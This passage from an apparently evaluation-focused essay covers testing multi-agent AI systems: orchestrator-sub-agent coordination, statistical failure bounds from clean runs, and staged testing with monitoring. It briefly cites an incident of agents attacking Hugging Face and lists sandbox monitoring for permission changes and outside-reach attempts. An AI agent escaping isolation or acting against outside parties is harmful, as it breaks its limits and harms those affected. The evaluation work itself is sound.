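*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) points out that research on agents sharing a codebase has mostly studied teams whose members know they are working together. Agents that work for different people in the same codebase have no agreement to work together, and an orchestrated system differs from both kinds of group.

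Identical choices are probably the result that carries over best to an orchestrator's sub-agents. Sub-agents that start together with similar briefs are in much the same position as Ezaki and colleagues' agents, especially if they share a search service that limits requests. The orchestrator can prevent identical choices by assigning different resources to each sub-agent, but only if it knows the limits.

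The problem of conflicting edits partly carries over. In Lyu and colleagues' study, all the sub-agents shared a folder, and the orchestrator divided the program into modules and integrated the results. On randomly drawn tasks, delegation raised the hidden-test pass rate by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost.

The voting result applies differently here because the orchestrator usually decides alone. It has only what its sub-agents report, so it may not match the near-perfect score of a single agent with all the facts. To test whether important facts reach the orchestrator, an evaluator can put a decisive fact in one sub-agent's sources and check whether that sub-agent's summary includes it.

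The fight over the server is least likely inside one orchestrated system, where one agent writes all the briefs. It could still happen if the orchestrator writes contradictory briefs, or if the users of two such systems want different things from the same server.

Anthropic tested only its own models, in settings it had invented, and expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because their contexts differ. The findings on group decisions and the fight over the server come from hundreds of episodes, so chance can't explain the main results, but those on branch names and the job queue each come from a single observation. Model generations differ so much that a result for Opus 4.6 is a poor guide to Mythos 5. Lyu and colleagues found a similar difference between generations in orchestrated systems. On one hard task, sub-agents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47% to 77%, but added only 2 percentage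 points to the 88% that GPT-6.1 Sol reached alone.

### Bounding a failure that has not happened

Suppose a system of 100 agents completes ten runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, $n$ runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

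For ten runs the exact bound is 26%. The approximation gives 30%, and becomes accurate as $n$ grows.

Each run counts as one independent observation, so there are ten. As with sub-agents' results, the agents in one run aren't separate samples, because a problem like the flooded job queue affects all of them at once. Counting each agent would give 1,000 observations and a bound of 0.3%, which is too low.

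Even if the agents were independent, the smaller number would answer a different question. It would bound the failure rate of one agent. If a single failing agent is enough to bring down the system, a group of 100 could fail in up to

$$1-0.997^{100}\approx26\%$$

of runs, the same as before. If the system fails only when several agents fail together, the rate depends on how correlated they are, which clean runs can't show.

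At Lyu and colleagues' $500 per long run, low bounds are expensive:

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $5,000 |
| 59 | 5% | $29,500 |
| 299 | 1% | $149,500 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | about $1.5 million |

A single failure raises the bound considerably. With one failure in ten runs, it is 39%.

The bound also applies only to runs of the length tested. Ten clean runs of 12 hours amount to 120 hours, which puts an upper bound of about 2.5% per hour on the failure rate if the risk is constant. A system with that rate would fail within a week of continuous work about 98% of the time. Assuming a constant risk is optimistic if conflicts and unfinished work pile up.

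The runs must also be independent in practice. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR investigated the attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The investigation is evidence that supposedly isolated agents may not stay independent.

Because repeating runs takes so many resources, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend looking for rare failures by creating difficult conditions, as in fault injection. To estimate how often these failures happen in ordinary use, an evaluator also needs to know how often the conditions occur. Suppose operating records show that a shared database goes down in 1% of runs, and the system fails in 6 of 20 runs with a planted outage. Outages then cause a failure in about 0.3% of all runs, with an upper bound of about 0.5% based on the 20 runs. Measuring a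 rate that low directly would take thousands of runs. However, the estimate covers only failures caused by database outages, not those caused by conditions that nobody thought to create.

### From simulation to deployment

Reid and colleagues, who wrote their guide for Australia's Gradient Institute, propose testing in four stages, each of which exposes the outside world to a little more risk. Their stages are in the first column, and the rest applies them to the failures described above:

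| Stage | What the evaluator does | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Runs the group in a simplified environment and varies its size, start times and prompts | How many agents make the same choice, the load on each shared resource, the group size at which results get worse |
| Sandbox | Adds realistic tools and data without outside effects, and plants outages and contradictory instructions | Conflicting and abandoned work, request rates, messages between agents, changes to permissions, attempts to reach anything outside |
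| Limited deployment | Gives the system a small amount of real work under close supervision | How often people step in and why, failures that earlier stages didn't show, how long people take to trace a problem |
| Full deployment | Keeps monitoring and gives users a way to report problems | Changes from the levels seen in the limited deployment, new kinds of failure, changes of model or prompt |

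If two stages give conflicting results, the evaluator should find out why before going further. A group that shares a resource well in simulation but overloads it in the sandbox may be reacting to a delay that the simulation left out.

The agents should have the same models, prompts and tools in the simulation as in deployment. Even then, simulations can mislead in several ways, according to Reid and colleagues. For example, a short run may end before the agents adapt to each other, and a game may not resemble the real job.

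To allow for this, they suggest multiplying the failure rate seen in simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. If the simulation produced no failures, the result is zero whatever the factor, so it makes more sense to multiply the upper bound on the failure rate. After ten clean runs that bound is about 26%, and a factor of 2 gives a planning figure of about 52%, which mainly shows that ten runs are too few. The factor is a judgement, and nobody has measured what it should be for these systems.

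Monitoring has to cover work in progress as well as results. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) argues that records of finished pull requests leave out how agents claimed tasks, divided them and collided. In Anthropic's game experiment, a list of merged changes would have left out most of what the Sonnet 4.6 agents did. Agents' explanations are useful but can't replace a log of their actions, because the reasoning a model writes down may not match what produced the action.

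People can't supervise a group in which every agent sends 30 requests a second, so the scaffolding needs automatic limits on requests, spending and the number of agents. The evaluator should trigger each limit in the sandbox to check that it works.

Reid and colleagues warn that close supervision in a limited deployment can hide failures. If a person settles every conflict between agents, the records will contain few unresolved conflicts, but that person may not be there after the full launch. Evaluators can measure this effect by reducing supervision in steps, starting with work that is easy to undo, and comparing the failure rate at each step. After a change of base model, the evaluator should return at least to the sandbox, because the new model may coordinate differently from the one it replaces.
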